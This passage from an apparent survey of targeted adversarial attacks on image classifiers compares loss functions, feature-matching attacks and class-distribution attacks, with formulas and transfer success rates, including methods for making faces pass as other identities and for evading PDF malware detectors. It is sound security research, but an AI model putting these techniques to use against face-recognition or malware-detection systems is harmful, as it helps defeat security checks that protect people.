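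### Why random resizing helps

All of these attacks combined momentum with two other techniques. One smooths the gradient with a small filter, which approximates averaging it over slightly shifted copies of the image. The other, called diverse inputs, randomly resizes and pads the image at each step before computing the gradient.

When Zhao and colleagues tried the techniques one at a time with cross-entropy, random resizing alone gave substantial targeted transfer, while smoothing or momentum alone made little difference. All three together worked best. They suggest that resizing helps because the perturbation has to keep working as the image changes size and position, so it cannot depend on details that the surrogate recognises at only one exact alignment. The smoothing filter adds less variety because it stays the same throughout the attack. Momentum helps the solver avoid poor solutions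 but does little to find a more accurate direction towards the target class.

### Whether to push the other classes down

The margin loss measures the gap between the target logit and the highest other logit, and the label changes exactly when the target logit becomes the larger of the two. However, Zhao and colleagues found that, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the margin loss did 20% worse on average than the logit loss. They suggest that suppressing other classes is unnecessary for transfer and may keep the target logit from rising as high. A low $\kappa$ would make the results even worse, because the loss would stop changing long before step 300.

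Two other studies warn against ignoring the non-target classes. *On Single-Model Transferable Targeted Attacks* notes that the logit loss can let the original class's logit rise along with the target's, and proposes a balanced version that accounts for both logits. *Simple Techniques are Sufficient for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2023) similarly adds a term to cross-entropy that pushes the image away from its original class.

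Weng and colleagues tested a range between these positions by dividing every logit by a constant $T$ before computing cross-entropy. In the example with logits of 20, 10, 8 and 0, setting $T = 5$ raises the gradient on the target's logit from about 0.00005 to 0.04. It also spreads the downward push more evenly across the three rivals, which receive about 55%, 37% and 7% of it instead of 88%, 12% and almost none.

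As $T$ grows, the push spreads over all the classes equally. Weng and colleagues show that cross-entropy then turns into the logit loss. The gradient with respect to the last layer's features becomes approximately

$$-\frac{1}{T}\Big(W_t - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i W_i\Big) \approx -\frac{W_t}{T},$$

where $W_i$ holds the classifier's weights for class $i$, $N$ is the number of classes, and the average of the weights is close to zero. The logit loss has gradient $-W_t$. The factor $1/T$ makes no difference to a solver that keeps only the sign.

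The table gives targeted success rates on DenseNet-121 after 300 steps, from two surrogates.

| Loss | From ResNet-50 | From VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, $T = 0.5$ | 19.5% | 0.1% |
| Cross-entropy, $T = 1$ (unmodified) | 42.7% | 0.3% |
| Cross-entropy, $T = 2$ | 67.7% | 1.6% |
| Cross-entropy, $T = 5$ | 77.8% | 7.8% |
| Cross-entropy, $T = 10$ | 77.0% | 11.7% |
| Cross-entropy, $T = 20$ | 74.3% | 13.8% |
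| Logit | 71.8% | 13.9% |

With ResNet-50 as the source model, the best setting lies between plain cross-entropy and the logit loss, so some pressure on the other classes seems to help, provided it is not concentrated on one or two of them. With VGG-16 as the source, the logit loss does at least as well as any of these values of $T$.

Weng and colleagues also tried a version that needs no tuning. It divides the logits by the gap between the two highest. The rescaled gap is then always 1, so the target's probability cannot exceed $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. This version reached 76.5% from ResNet-50 and 14.5% from VGG-16. Another version maximises the cosine of the angle between the image's last-layer features and the target's weights. Combined with $T = 5$, it gave the highest rate from ResNet-50, 82.4%, but on its own it reached only 0.5% from VGG-16.

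These gains did not carry over to Google Cloud Vision, where the target appeared for 16 of 100 images with the logit loss, 15 with $T = 5$ and 12 with the self-adjusting version. These differences are too small to rank the three on a sample of 100 images.

The best $T$ varies partly because some networks produce more widely spread logits than others. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (Weng, Luo and Li, 2024) therefore computes the divisor from each image's own logits, by subtracting the average logit from the highest and dividing the result by the standard deviation times a constant.

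The margin loss does better in a different kind of attack. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) compares losses in Square Attack, an untargeted method that queries the victim for its scores. With a limit of 15,000 queries on ResNet-50, the margin loss succeeded on 98.7% of images and cross-entropy on 85.0%. The margin loss always pushes the input toward whichever wrong class is currently closest, while cross-entropy only lowers the correct class's score. When the attack chose a wrong class early and kept it as the target, cross-entropy's success rate rose to 98.0%.

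### Surrogates that transfer badly

Changing the surrogate can matter more than changing the loss. Zhao and colleagues' results after 300 steps, with cross-entropy first and the logit loss second, were:

| Surrogate | On ResNet-50 | On DenseNet-121 | On VGG-16 | On Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | – | 42.6% / 72.5% | 30.4% / 62.7% | 4.1% / 9.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 19.4% / 43.7% | – | 10.9% / 38.7% | 3.5% / 7.6% |
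| VGG-16 | 0.6% / 11.2% | 0.1% / 13.2% | – | 0% / 0.9% |
| Inception-v3 | 2.4% / 2.9% | 2.9% / 5.3% | 2.0% / 3.7% | – |

With VGG-16 as the surrogate, cross-entropy almost never produced the target label on the other models. Extra steps did not help, and its success rate on DenseNet-121 was 0.5% after 20 steps and 0.1% after 300. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because VGG-16 lacks skip connections, which carry activations past one or more layers. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 have them, and earlier work had found that they make transferable examples easier to generate. Inception-v3 is also a poor surrogate and is the hardest of the four to fool, perhaps because its design differs most from the others.

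### Additions since 2024

Some recent work keeps these losses and changes other parts of the attack. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) fine-tunes the finished adversarial example and averages the intermediate results. When transferring from DenseNet-121 to VGG-16, this raised the targeted success rate of cross-entropy from 11.3% to 50.3%. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) attacks many small regions of the image as well as the whole. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, it raised the average success rate of cross-entropy from 0.2% to 10.2%, close to what the logit loss achieves alone with that surrogate.

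In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues found much lower targeted success rates for the logit loss than Zhao and colleagues had. Examples crafted on ResNet-50 reached the target class on VGG-16 for 22.8% of images, compared with 62.7% in the earlier study, and on ResNet-50 itself for only 57.2%. The two studies' figures do not measure the same thing, because the benchmark's default solver uses momentum without random resizing, and Wang and colleagues recommend newer ResNet weights that are harder to attack. The results still show that near-certain success on the surrogate depends on the solver and the model as well as the loss.

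In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the Poincaré-triplet loss had a lower average success rate over all the models than the logit loss (11.6% against 14.8%), although they write that it improves on the logit loss. It reached the target on every image on ResNet-50 but on 5.0% of images on VGG-16. *Everywhere Attack* reached 64.2% on VGG-16, and L2T, which also transforms the image before computing each gradient, reached 80.5%. Wang and colleagues warn against comparing different kinds of attack directly, since an attacker can combine a better loss with a better transformation.

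## Matching the features of one target image

A feature-point objective makes an image's features match those of one target image. The loss doesn't include class scores, so any change of label is a side effect. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) showed that this works with changes too small to notice. They call the altered image the source and the target image the guide.

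### Imitating a guide image

Write $\varphi(x)$ for the features of image $x$ at the chosen layer, $x_s$ for the source and $x_g$ for the guide. Sabour and colleagues solve

$$\min_{x} \; \|\varphi(x) - \varphi(x_g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_s\|_\infty \le 10/255 .$$

No colour value may change by more than 10 brightness levels, a tighter limit than the usual 16. The optimiser is a version of L-BFGS that keeps every value within its limits. Szegedy and colleagues had used L-BFGS earlier.

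Most of the experiments use CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, and its FC7 layer, which has 4,096 features and comes just before the class scores. For 100 random pairs of source and guide images, CaffeNet never gave the altered image the source's label, and it gave the guide's label in 95% of cases. On other networks, including AlexNet and GoogLeNet, the altered image got the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases.

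The images transferred mainly as untargeted attacks. Other networks misclassified 54% of them on average, but usually as a class other than the guide's, even though the images' features in the original network matched the guide's almost perfectly.

### Whether the features look natural

A network can mislabel an image whose features are unlike those of any real photograph. Sabour and colleagues ran several tests to see whether their altered images were outliers of this kind.

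They first found the three nearest training images to each altered image and to its guide in FC7 feature space. On CaffeNet, the altered image and its guide shared all three neighbours in 71% of pairs and at least two in 95%. The altered images had also moved far from their sources. Only 8% were closer to their source than two images of the source's class typically are to each other.

Sabour and colleagues next examined local density. They fitted a Gaussian distribution, centred on the guide, to the features of 15 of its 20 nearest neighbours. They then compared the likelihoods under this distribution of the altered image, the five remaining neighbours, and the guide's 41st to 50th neighbours. The altered images fitted the distribution well.

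A Gaussian may describe the region badly if the real images lie on a curved surface or far apart, so they added a measure of angular consistency that does not depend on that shape. For a point $z$ near the guide's features $g$, and $k$ reference neighbours $x_i$, it is

$$\Omega(z,g) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{(x_i - z)\cdot(x_i - g)}{\|x_i - z\|\,\|x_i - g\|}.$$

Each term is the cosine of the angle between the direction from $z$ to a neighbour and the direction from $g$ to the same neighbour. The average is 1 if the two directions match for every neighbour, and it falls if $z$ lies off to one side of the group. By this measure too, the altered images resembled ordinary neighbours of the guide.

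To some extent these results follow from the objective. The attack minimises the distance to the guide, and on FC7 it removed about 88% of that distance, so the altered image was bound to share much of the guide's neighbourhood. The comparison with images that Sabour and colleagues made using the decision-boundary method of Szegedy and colleagues is more informative. These images have no guide, so they were scored against their own nearest neighbours. They were also misclassified, but they were not close to their neighbours and fitted the local Gaussian poorly.

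Feature matching also changes which units are active more than a boundary attack does. Among the FC7 units that were active for either the source or the altered image, only 12% were active for both after feature matching, compared with 39% after a boundary attack. At the fifth convolutional layer, the figures were 33% and 70%. The number of active units at that layer hardly changed, so feature matching switched some units off and others on.

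### Random weights, digits and a fine-tuned network

One explanation for ordinary adversarial examples is that networks behave almost linearly, so many tiny pixel changes add up. Sabour and colleagues tested whether this also explains feature matching. They replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source image and solved the same problem. At least 80% of the distance to the guide always remained, so the full attack must rely on the network's nonlinearity.

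They also repeated the attack on copies of CaffeNet with random orthonormal weights, which preserve lengths and angles as far as possible. The table gives the average share of the original distance to the guide that remained after the attack.

| Budget, in brightness levels | FC7, trained | FC7, random | Conv2, trained | Conv2, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 34% | 79% | 89% |
| 10 | 12% | 12% | 66% | 78% |
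| 15 | 7% | 7% | 57% | 71% |
| 25 | 5% | 5% | 45% | 58% |

At FC7, the attack worked as well on the random network as on the trained one. With ordinary random weights, it did worse at small budgets, leaving 26% of the distance at a budget of 10 levels, but it caught up at 25. Sabour and colleagues suggest that the vulnerability may come from the structure of deep networks and not from training. The result also means that a low loss is weak evidence of success. A random network has learned nothing about any class, so an image can get very close to the guide in its feature space without acquiring anything typical of the guide's class.

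The method was unreliable in two settings. On handwritten digits and other low-resolution images, it worked for some pairs, but for others Sabour and colleagues had to raise the budget until traces of the guide became visible. It also often failed at FC7 on a CaffeNet fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles, although matching the raw class scores still worked. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning had distorted the FC7 features, so that Euclidean distance between them no longer measured similarity.

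L-BFGS is slow, and later software replaced it. CleverHans, a library of standard attacks, offers feature matching with repeated fixed-size steps, according to *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016). The user chooses the step size, the number of steps and the layer.

### The Activation Attack

Inkawhich and colleagues turned feature matching into a targeted transfer attack in their work on feature-space perturbations. Their Activation Attack minimises

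$$J = \|\varphi_L(x_t) - \varphi_L(x)\|_2,$$

where $\varphi_L$ gives the surrogate's features at layer $L$ and $x_t$ is a picture from the target class. This is the square root of the earlier loss, and taking the root changes only the length of the gradient, not its direction. The momentum solver rescales every gradient anyway, so in practice the two losses are the same. The attack differs from that of Sabour and colleagues in its solver, its choice of layer and its choice of target picture.

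The attack draws a target class at random, then uses the rule described earlier to pick the library image whose features are farthest from the source's. The library holds 100 images per class for CIFAR-10 and 20 per class for ImageNet. The momentum solver then runs for ten steps, each using a tenth of the budget.

Inkawhich and colleagues assume that a small change to the pixels can move an image's features into the target class's region, that the victim model has learned features similar to the surrogate's, and that the target class lies in a similar direction in both models. They trained both models on the same kind of data, which makes these similarities more plausible.

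The main experiment uses the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset and $\epsilon = 0.07$, or about 18 brightness levels. The baseline is a boundary attack with the same momentum solver. The victim model is ResNet-50. The figures for the surrogates themselves come from the same paper's *Supplemental Material*, by Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues.

| Surrogate | Attack | Targeted success on the surrogate | Targeted success on ResNet-50 |
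|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Momentum boundary attack | 99.1% | 42.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | Activation Attack | 99.8% | 75.1% |
| VGG19 | Momentum boundary attack | 91.4% | 37.7% |
| VGG19 | Activation Attack | 99.3% | 55.6% |

With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim, the Activation Attack produced the chosen label more often than the boundary attack, by 32.6 percentage points on the victim and by less than one on the surrogate. Its error rate on the victim, which counts any wrong label, was 91.5%, against 84.1% for the boundary attack, so its advantage was mostly in producing the chosen label.

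This test favours the Activation Attack in two ways. The attack's figures come from the best of many layers that Inkawhich and colleagues tried, while the boundary attack had no comparable setting to tune. Both attacks also stopped after ten steps, which is few for a targeted boundary attack.

In a further experiment in the supplement, using photographs of house numbers, Inkawhich and colleagues removed part of the first advantage by choosing the layer from the surrogate alone, before testing on any victim. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, the Activation Attack then beat the momentum attack by an average of 10.3 points over five victims. With VGG19, it beat the momentum attack by 13.4 points, but it beat the stronger baseline, a boundary attack without momentum, by only about 7. These leads were much smaller than on CIFAR-10.

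### Dependence on one picture

The choice of the farthest library image deserves a closer look. Write the target picture's features as $m + e$, where $m$ is the class mean and $e$ is whatever is peculiar to this picture, and write $s$ for the source's features. The squared distance is

$$\|m + e - s\|^2 = \|m - s\|^2 + 2\,e\cdot(m - s) + \|e\|^2 .$$

The first term is the same for every picture in the class, so the rule selects the picture with the largest sum of the other two. The middle term is large for pictures that lie beyond the class mean as seen from the source, and aiming at those may help move the image well into the target region. The last term is large for pictures that are simply unusual, such as the one at (4, 2) in the two-number example. Either term can make the distance large, and the attacker cannot tell from the distance which one did.

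The choice of target image seems to matter little on the surrogate if the attack can get close enough to the target's features. Sabour and colleagues picked target images at random from those the network classified correctly, and the network still gave the adversarial images the target's label at least 95% of the time. The choice matters more when the adversarial image has to transfer to another model.

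Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Any Target Can be Offense*, provide evidence of this from a generator, a network that outputs the perturbation for a source image in one pass, guided by the features of one target picture. They trained it on three selections of 325 pictures per class: the easiest for a classifier to classify, the hardest, and a random sample. The selection strongly affected the success rate, and blurred or partly hidden objects made the results worse. They therefore prefer pictures with a low classification loss, both in training and when they attack. This rule favours clear examples of the class, whereas the farthest-image rule can favour odd ones.

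Data poisoning is a looser parallel, in which the attacker alters some of the training images so that the trained model misclassifies one particular image. *MetaPoison* (2020) reports widely different success rates for 20 aeroplane images and concludes that the image mattered more than the pair of classes. In that case the image is the one under attack, not one whose features the attacker tries to match, but the result shows how much images of one class can differ in a network's features.

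An attacker can target the average features of several images instead of the features of one. *Adversarial examples for generative models* (2017) does this in attacks on networks that compress an image into a short vector and then reconstruct it. The target is the mean of many images' vectors. This helps when no suitable image exists. To make the network output a digit with a particular slant, for example, the attacker can average the vectors of digits that slant more and less.

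### What Euclidean distance counts

Euclidean distance weights every feature equally, including where in the picture something appears. A convolutional layer keeps a coarse map of the image, with one set of activations for each position. Suppose one channel detects dogs and has four positions. A dog on the left gives (5, 0, 0, 0) and a dog on the right gives (0, 0, 0, 5). The distance between these is $\sqrt{50}$, about 7.1. A picture with no dog gives (0, 0, 0, 0), which is 5 away from either. By this measure, an image with a dog in the wrong place is a worse match than an image without a dog.

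Gao and colleagues tested two replacements that ignore position. The simpler one matches only the mean and variance of each channel, which are the same for the dog on the left and the dog on the right. The other treats the activations at each position as one vector and compares the two sets of vectors:

$$\underset{i,j}{\mathrm{avg}}\; k(s_i, s_j) + \underset{i,j}{\mathrm{avg}}\; k(t_i, t_j) - 2\,\underset{i,j}{\mathrm{avg}}\; k(s_i, t_j).$$

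Here $s_i$ is a vector from the altered image, $t_j$ is a vector from the target image, and $k$ measures how similar two vectors are. The best version used $k(s,t) = (s \cdot t)^2$. Shuffling the positions doesn't change the result, because the averages run over all pairs.

Both replacements use one target picture from a library of 20 per class, with the same momentum solver and budget as the Activation Attack. When the target was the class that ranked second for the original image, Activation Attack examples crafted on DenseNet-121 made ResNet-50 predict the target class for 18.9% of images. The rate was 28.4% for matching means and variances, and 38.0% for comparing sets of vectors. So a good part of the Activation Attack's weakness came from its distance measure, not its reliance on a single picture. However, the target picture for each method was the farthest one by that method's own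 measure, so some of the gain may come from better targets.

Position is only one kind of irrelevant detail. Suppose a layer has 4,096 features, of which 100 determine the class and differ by 1 between source and target, while the other 3,996 differ by 0.5. The squared distance is $100 + 999 = 1{,}099$, and the class features contribute 9% of it. An attack could match all the other features perfectly and reduce the distance itself by 70% without changing the class features. These numbers are invented, but the more features a layer has, the more an attack can reduce the distance in this way.

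Distance in feature space also says little about how much the pixels must change. Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *JMA*, work this out for small changes. Let $J$ be the matrix of slopes that gives the change in each feature for a change in each pixel value. To move the features by $d$, the shortest possible change to the image has squared length

$$d^{\top}(JJ^{\top})^{-1}d .$$

If one feature changes by 4 per unit of pixel change and another by 0.5, and they depend on different pixels, moving the first by 4 takes 1 unit of pixel change and moving the second by 1 takes 2 units. The point that is nearer in feature space therefore requires twice as much pixel change. For this reason, the method of Tondi and colleagues looks for the point in the target region that requires the least pixel change, which need not be the nearest one or match any real picture's features.

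### Close to the target but outside its region

A feature-point attack on a classifier succeeds only if the later layers map the perturbed image's features to the target label. On ImageNet, the Activation Attack often failed to achieve this even on its own surrogate, DenseNet-121. According to the supplement, it made the surrogate output the target class for 20.1% of images, compared with almost 100% for the momentum boundary attack. It changed the label on 98.1% of images, but most were assigned to a class other than the target.

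Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that the attack got near the target image but not near enough. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and larger feature maps than CIFAR-10, so there are more boundaries in the way, and the budget and number of steps were fixed. In the main paper, they also say that the classes were poorly separated at every layer they examined, so moving towards one image may not move towards a large region of its class. They propose aiming at the centre of several target images instead.

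Matching one picture can still succeed. Sabour and colleagues reached the guide's class at least 95% of the time on networks trained on ImageNet, with a smaller perturbation budget. But they matched a layer just before the class scores, where little later processing could undo the resemblance, and they allowed up to 500 iterations in their neighbour tests. The Activation Attack took ten steps, used distant pictures as targets, and matched a much earlier layer, which Inkawhich and colleagues had chosen because it transferred well. Because the two attacks differ in all these ways, their results do not show which difference mattered most.

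In their later work on feature distributions, Inkawhich and colleagues say the attack's main limits are its reliance on one carefully chosen image and its low success on ImageNet.

### Attacks without labels or class scores

The attacker needs very little information for feature matching. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the method takes a target image and a layer instead of a target label. It needs no extra training and works on networks that have no class scores.

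The clearest case is face recognition, where a practical system has to recognise people who were not in its training data. Its developers therefore remove the network's last layer, and the system compares features directly. It stores a template for each person, often the average of the features from several photographs, and accepts a new photograph if its features are close enough to the template. An attack on class labels cannot target people who were not in the training data, because the network has no labels for them.

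Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, designed their method for such systems. LOTS, short for layerwise origin-target synthesis, accepts any feature vector $t$ as its target, whether it comes from one picture, an average or nowhere in particular. It repeats the step

$$x \leftarrow x - \frac{g}{\max|g|}, \qquad g = \nabla_x\, \tfrac12\,\|t - \varphi(x)\|^2,$$

until the features are close enough to $t$ or the network gives the label the attacker wants. The pixel value with the steepest gradient moves by one brightness level, and the others move by proportionally less. A sign step would move them all equally, as *FAME* (2026) notes. That paper, on explaining the decisions of image classifiers and face-recognition systems, uses the same update to bring one face's features closer to another's.

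Rozsa and colleagues tried to make photographs of 12 people pass as each of the 2,622 identities in a large face dataset. They set the systems to wrongly accept one in 1,000 comparisons between different people. LOTS made each of the six people who were not in the dataset pass as every identity, whether the system measured Euclidean distance or the angle between feature vectors. When LOTS used the same features to attack the complete classifier, it succeeded about 98.3% of the time. Most failures involved the same 40 or so identities, regardless of the starting photograph.

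A face-recognition system of this kind accepts everything within a fixed distance of the template, so an attack that can keep reducing the distance will eventually succeed. Closeness is not always enough against a classifier, because its later layers can still assign a different class to an image that is close to the target. LOTS also has no fixed perturbation budget, only a limit of 500 steps, and Tondi and colleagues criticise it for leaving the size of the change uncontrolled. An attacker who fixes the budget cannot be sure of getting close enough.

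A target image can also represent a class for which the attack has no label. Sun and colleagues trained their generator on 200 ImageNet classes, then gave it target images from the other 800. With a perturbation budget of 16 levels, it made its ResNet-50 surrogate predict the target class 41.7% of the time for unseen classes and 96.6% of the time for training classes. An earlier generator that takes only a class label succeeded 0.05% of the time on unseen classes. Because matching a single image doesn't require a fixed list of classes, it is also a natural choice for attacking encoders that place images and text in a shared feature space.

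Feature matching needs a picture whose features the attacker can copy. Some classifiers give an image several labels at once, and with 20 possible labels there are more than a million combinations. Tondi and colleagues note that an attacker who wants an arbitrary combination may have no picture that shows it.

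## Aiming at a class distribution in a hidden layer

A distribution objective replaces the single target image with a statistical description of the whole class. An early version, for evading malware detectors, describes the class in terms of the detector's inputs. The Feature Distribution Attack of 2020 uses the activations in a hidden layer of an image classifier instead.

### A density term for evading detectors

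*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) studies detectors that give each file a score $g(x)$ and classify it as malicious if the score is above zero. The attacker starts from a malicious file and lowers its score without changing the file by more than a set distance.

Lowering the score alone can fail. The score acts as an estimate of how likely a file is to be malicious given its contents, regardless of how common those contents are. Training does not determine its value in regions with almost no training files. The descent may get stuck on a flat stretch there before it reaches the boundary, or it may end at a point that the attacker's surrogate classifies as benign but the real detector classifies as malicious.

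Biggio and colleagues therefore add a reward for being close to known legitimate files $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

$$\min_x \; g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-d(x,\,x_i)/h}.$$

The average of the exponentials is a kernel density estimate, which measures how densely legitimate files surround $x$. Here $d$ is the distance, and $h$ sets how quickly a file's influence fades as that distance grows. With $h = 10$, a legitimate file at a distance of 5 contributes 0.61 to the sum and one at a distance of 50 contributes 0.007, so the attack moves $x$ mainly towards its nearest legitimate neighbours. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives an ordinary boundary attack.

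On handwritten digits, the attack made a linear classifier classify a 3 as a 7. With $\lambda = 0$, the altered image hardly resembled a 7, although the classifier reliably classified it as a 7. With $\lambda = 10$, the image looked like a mixture of the two digits, but the classifier's score fell more slowly.

The main test classified PDF files by their counts of about 100 keywords. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, because removal can corrupt the file. Without the density term, adding five to ten keywords almost always let a file evade a linear support vector machine, which has a straight boundary. Neural networks were much harder to evade, because their scores were nearly flat away from the boundary, so gradient descent stalled. With the density term, more files evaded the neural networks and a support vector machine with a curved boundary, but fewer evaded the linear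 one.

This pattern suggests that much of the density term's benefit came from giving the attack a direction where the detector's own gradient had almost vanished. A linear score has the same gradient everywhere, so the plain attack already takes the shortest path and the density term only makes the path longer.

Density may matter differently when the attacker cannot inspect the victim model. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) treats each classifier as defining a probability distribution over images of the target class. An adversarial example transfers poorly if it has high density under the distribution of the classifier used to craft it but low density under the victim's. An image with strong visual evidence of the target class should have high density under both.

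### One small network for each class and layer

Kernel averages work poorly with very many features, because even the nearest examples are far away. In the Feature Distribution Attack, Inkawhich and colleagues train a classifier on the features instead. The attack has four steps:

1. Choose a target class and an internal layer $l$ of the surrogate, and cut off all the later layers.
2. Pass labelled training images through what remains and collect their features, $f_l(x)$.
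3. Train a small auxiliary network to estimate the probability that a set of features came from an image of the target class and not from any other class. The surrogate's own weights stay fixed.
4. Attach the auxiliary network to the shortened surrogate, and use the momentum solver to change the image so that the estimated probability rises towards 1.

The auxiliary network has two hidden layers of 200 units and one output. Write $q_t$ for its output on the altered image, and $q_s$ for the output of a similar network trained on the source image's class. The three variants of the attack are

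$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{plain:} \quad & \max_{\delta} \; q_t \\
\text{source-lowering:} \quad & \max_{\delta} \; \lambda\, q_t - (1-\lambda)\, q_s \\
\text{feature-disrupting:} \quad & \max_{\delta} \; q_t + \eta\, \frac{\|f_l(x+\delta) - f_l(x)\|_2}{\|f_l(x)\|_2}
\end{aligned}
$$

with the usual perturbation budget. The source-lowering variant also pushes the image away from its original class, and needs a second auxiliary network to do so. The feature-disrupting variant rewards any movement away from the original features, whatever the direction. Inkawhich and colleagues use $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\eta = 10^{-6}$.

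The disruption term may take over once the auxiliary network is nearly certain, even though its weight is only one millionth and the ratio it multiplies is a relative change in the features. In practice the solver minimises $-\log q_t$, which flattens as confidence grows, like any cross-entropy loss. When $q_t$ reaches 0.999999, the slope of this loss with respect to the auxiliary network's raw score is also about a millionth. Because the solver rescales the gradient, whichever term contributes more to it at that point sets the direction. This is an inference from the formulas, as Inkawhich and colleagues report only that they found the weight by experiment.

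### Results on ImageNet

Inkawhich and colleagues first tested the attack on ten ImageNet classes, at layers throughout three surrogate models. They then trained auxiliary networks for all 1,000 classes at the best layer of DenseNet-121 and of ResNet-50. They assigned each source image a random target class and limited the perturbation to 16/255. The table gives targeted success rates.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 to VGG19 | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to VGG19 |
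|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Momentum boundary attack | 2.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Plain | 18.1% | 15.5% | 12.6% | 6.9% |
| Source-lowering | 23.4% | 21.7% | 15.9% | 10.2% |
| Feature-disrupting | 30.9% | 29.0% | 24.3% | 15.9% |

The plain attack reached the target on ResNet-50 about eight times as often as the momentum boundary attack. These figures probably overstate the advantage of the objective itself because, as in the Activation Attack's tests, every attack stopped after ten steps and only the feature attacks had a layer to tune.

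Both additions to the plain objective raised the error rate when adversarial examples were transferred from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50. The rate was 64.3% with the plain objective, 81.7% with the feature-disrupting variant and 91.9% with the source-lowering variant. But the feature-disrupting variant reached the chosen class more often.

In untargeted tests with smaller budgets, the attack lowers the estimated probability of the source class. Without the disruption term, it often did worse than the momentum boundary attack. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, the disruption term alone was the best attack by a small margin, although it uses no auxiliary network and no class information. The class model clearly contributes in targeted attacks, because the disruption term does not favour any class over another.

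VGG19 was a poor surrogate for this attack too. In the ten-class test, its best setting averaged 2.3% targeted success, compared with 34% for DenseNet-121 and 18% for ResNet-50. Inkawhich and colleagues left it out of the larger test. Their partial explanation is that its features separate the classes less well. They counted how many tiny steps it took to make an auxiliary network 99.9% confident in an image's own class, and how many it took for a different class. The gap between the two counts was much smaller in VGG19 than in the other surrogates, so its classes overlap more and moving towards one of them is less specific.

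### Adding the output loss and more layers

The surrogate's later layers can undo a resemblance to the target class, as with feature matching. In their follow-up, Inkawhich and colleagues measured how much each attack raised the estimated probability of the target class at each depth. The single-layer attack raised it to almost 100% at intermediate layers of the surrogate, but it dropped sharply in the last few layers.

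Their remedy was to put the surrogate's output back into the objective. Starting from the feature-disrupting variant, Inkawhich and colleagues subtract the cross-entropy loss for the target class, and they also allow several internal layers at once. With both changes, the objective is

$$\max_{\delta} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l}\left[ q_{t,l} + \eta\, \frac{\|f_l(x+\delta) - f_l(x)\|_2}{\|f_l(x)\|_2} \right] - \gamma\, H(x+\delta),$$

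where $N$ is the number of layers, $q_{t,l}$ is the output of the auxiliary network at layer $l$, and $H$ is the surrogate's cross-entropy loss for the target. The weight $\gamma$ is $10^{-4}$ in the main tests.

The table gives targeted success rates, each from 75,000 attacks: 15,000 source images with five random targets each.

| Objective | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | ResNet-50 to MobileNetv2 | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 |
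|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum boundary attack | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| One layer | 19.4% | 13.6% | 7.1% | 20.4% |
| One layer and output loss | 40.3% | 24.9% | 13.2% | 37.4% |
| Five layers | 38.6% | 31.0% | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| Five layers and output loss | 57.9% | 43.5% | 22.9% | 50.1% |

When attacks were transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, adding the output loss to a single-layer attack helped about as much as adding four more layers. Attacks using the output loss alone barely transferred. The output loss seems to work as a supplement, helping the last layers map features that already resemble the target class to the target label. It did not help when Inkawhich and colleagues transferred attacks from a surrogate with 1,000 classes to a victim with 15.

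The output loss lowered the error rate from 90.3% to 84.4% in the one-layer attack from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, but more of the victim's mistakes were the one the attacker chose.

In almost all cases, attacking a single surrogate at several layers also did better than a momentum boundary attack on an ensemble of up to five surrogates. Zhao and colleagues later reported that simple boundary losses beat the four-layer version in a test with no perturbation budget.

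The perturbation is also a useful starting point for an attacker who can query the victim. Inkawhich and colleagues combined it with a method that estimates the victim's gradient from its outputs, using the surrogate's gradient as a first guess. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim, targeted success rose from 57.9% with no queries to 70.5% with 100 and 92.9% with 2,000. When the starting perturbation came from the momentum boundary attack instead, 2,000 queries raised targeted success only from 3.0% to 14.9%.

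### Whether this is a boundary attack inside the network

One can object to calling any of this a distribution objective, because an auxiliary network is a classifier with two answers, "target" and "other", and so has a decision boundary. The first part of the surrogate and the auxiliary network together form a complete classifier from pixels to label, and the plain attack is a cross-entropy boundary attack on that classifier. A reviewer of the follow-up by Inkawhich and colleagues raised a related concern about notation and recommended that the formulas show the auxiliary network explicitly, because readers could mistake the probability for the surrogate's own output.

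The objection is right about the mathematics. Suppose that the auxiliary network trains on equal numbers of target and other images, as in the follow-up. The best output it can learn for features $f$ is

$$q_t = \frac{p(f \mid \text{target})}{p(f \mid \text{target}) + p(f \mid \text{other})}.$$

This depends only on the ratio of the two densities, so features that are extremely rare in the target class still score close to 1 if they are even rarer in every other class.

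Take a layer with one feature, normally distributed with a variance of 1, around 4 for the target class and around 0 for everything else. The formula gives

$$\log\frac{q_t}{1-q_t} = 4f - 8.$$

At $f = 4$, the centre of the target class, $q_t$ is 0.9997. At $f = 10$ it is even closer to 1, although target images with that value are about 66 million times rarer than those at $f = 4$. An attack that raises $q_t$ therefore keeps increasing $f$ as far as the budget allows, while one that raises the target class's density stops at 4.

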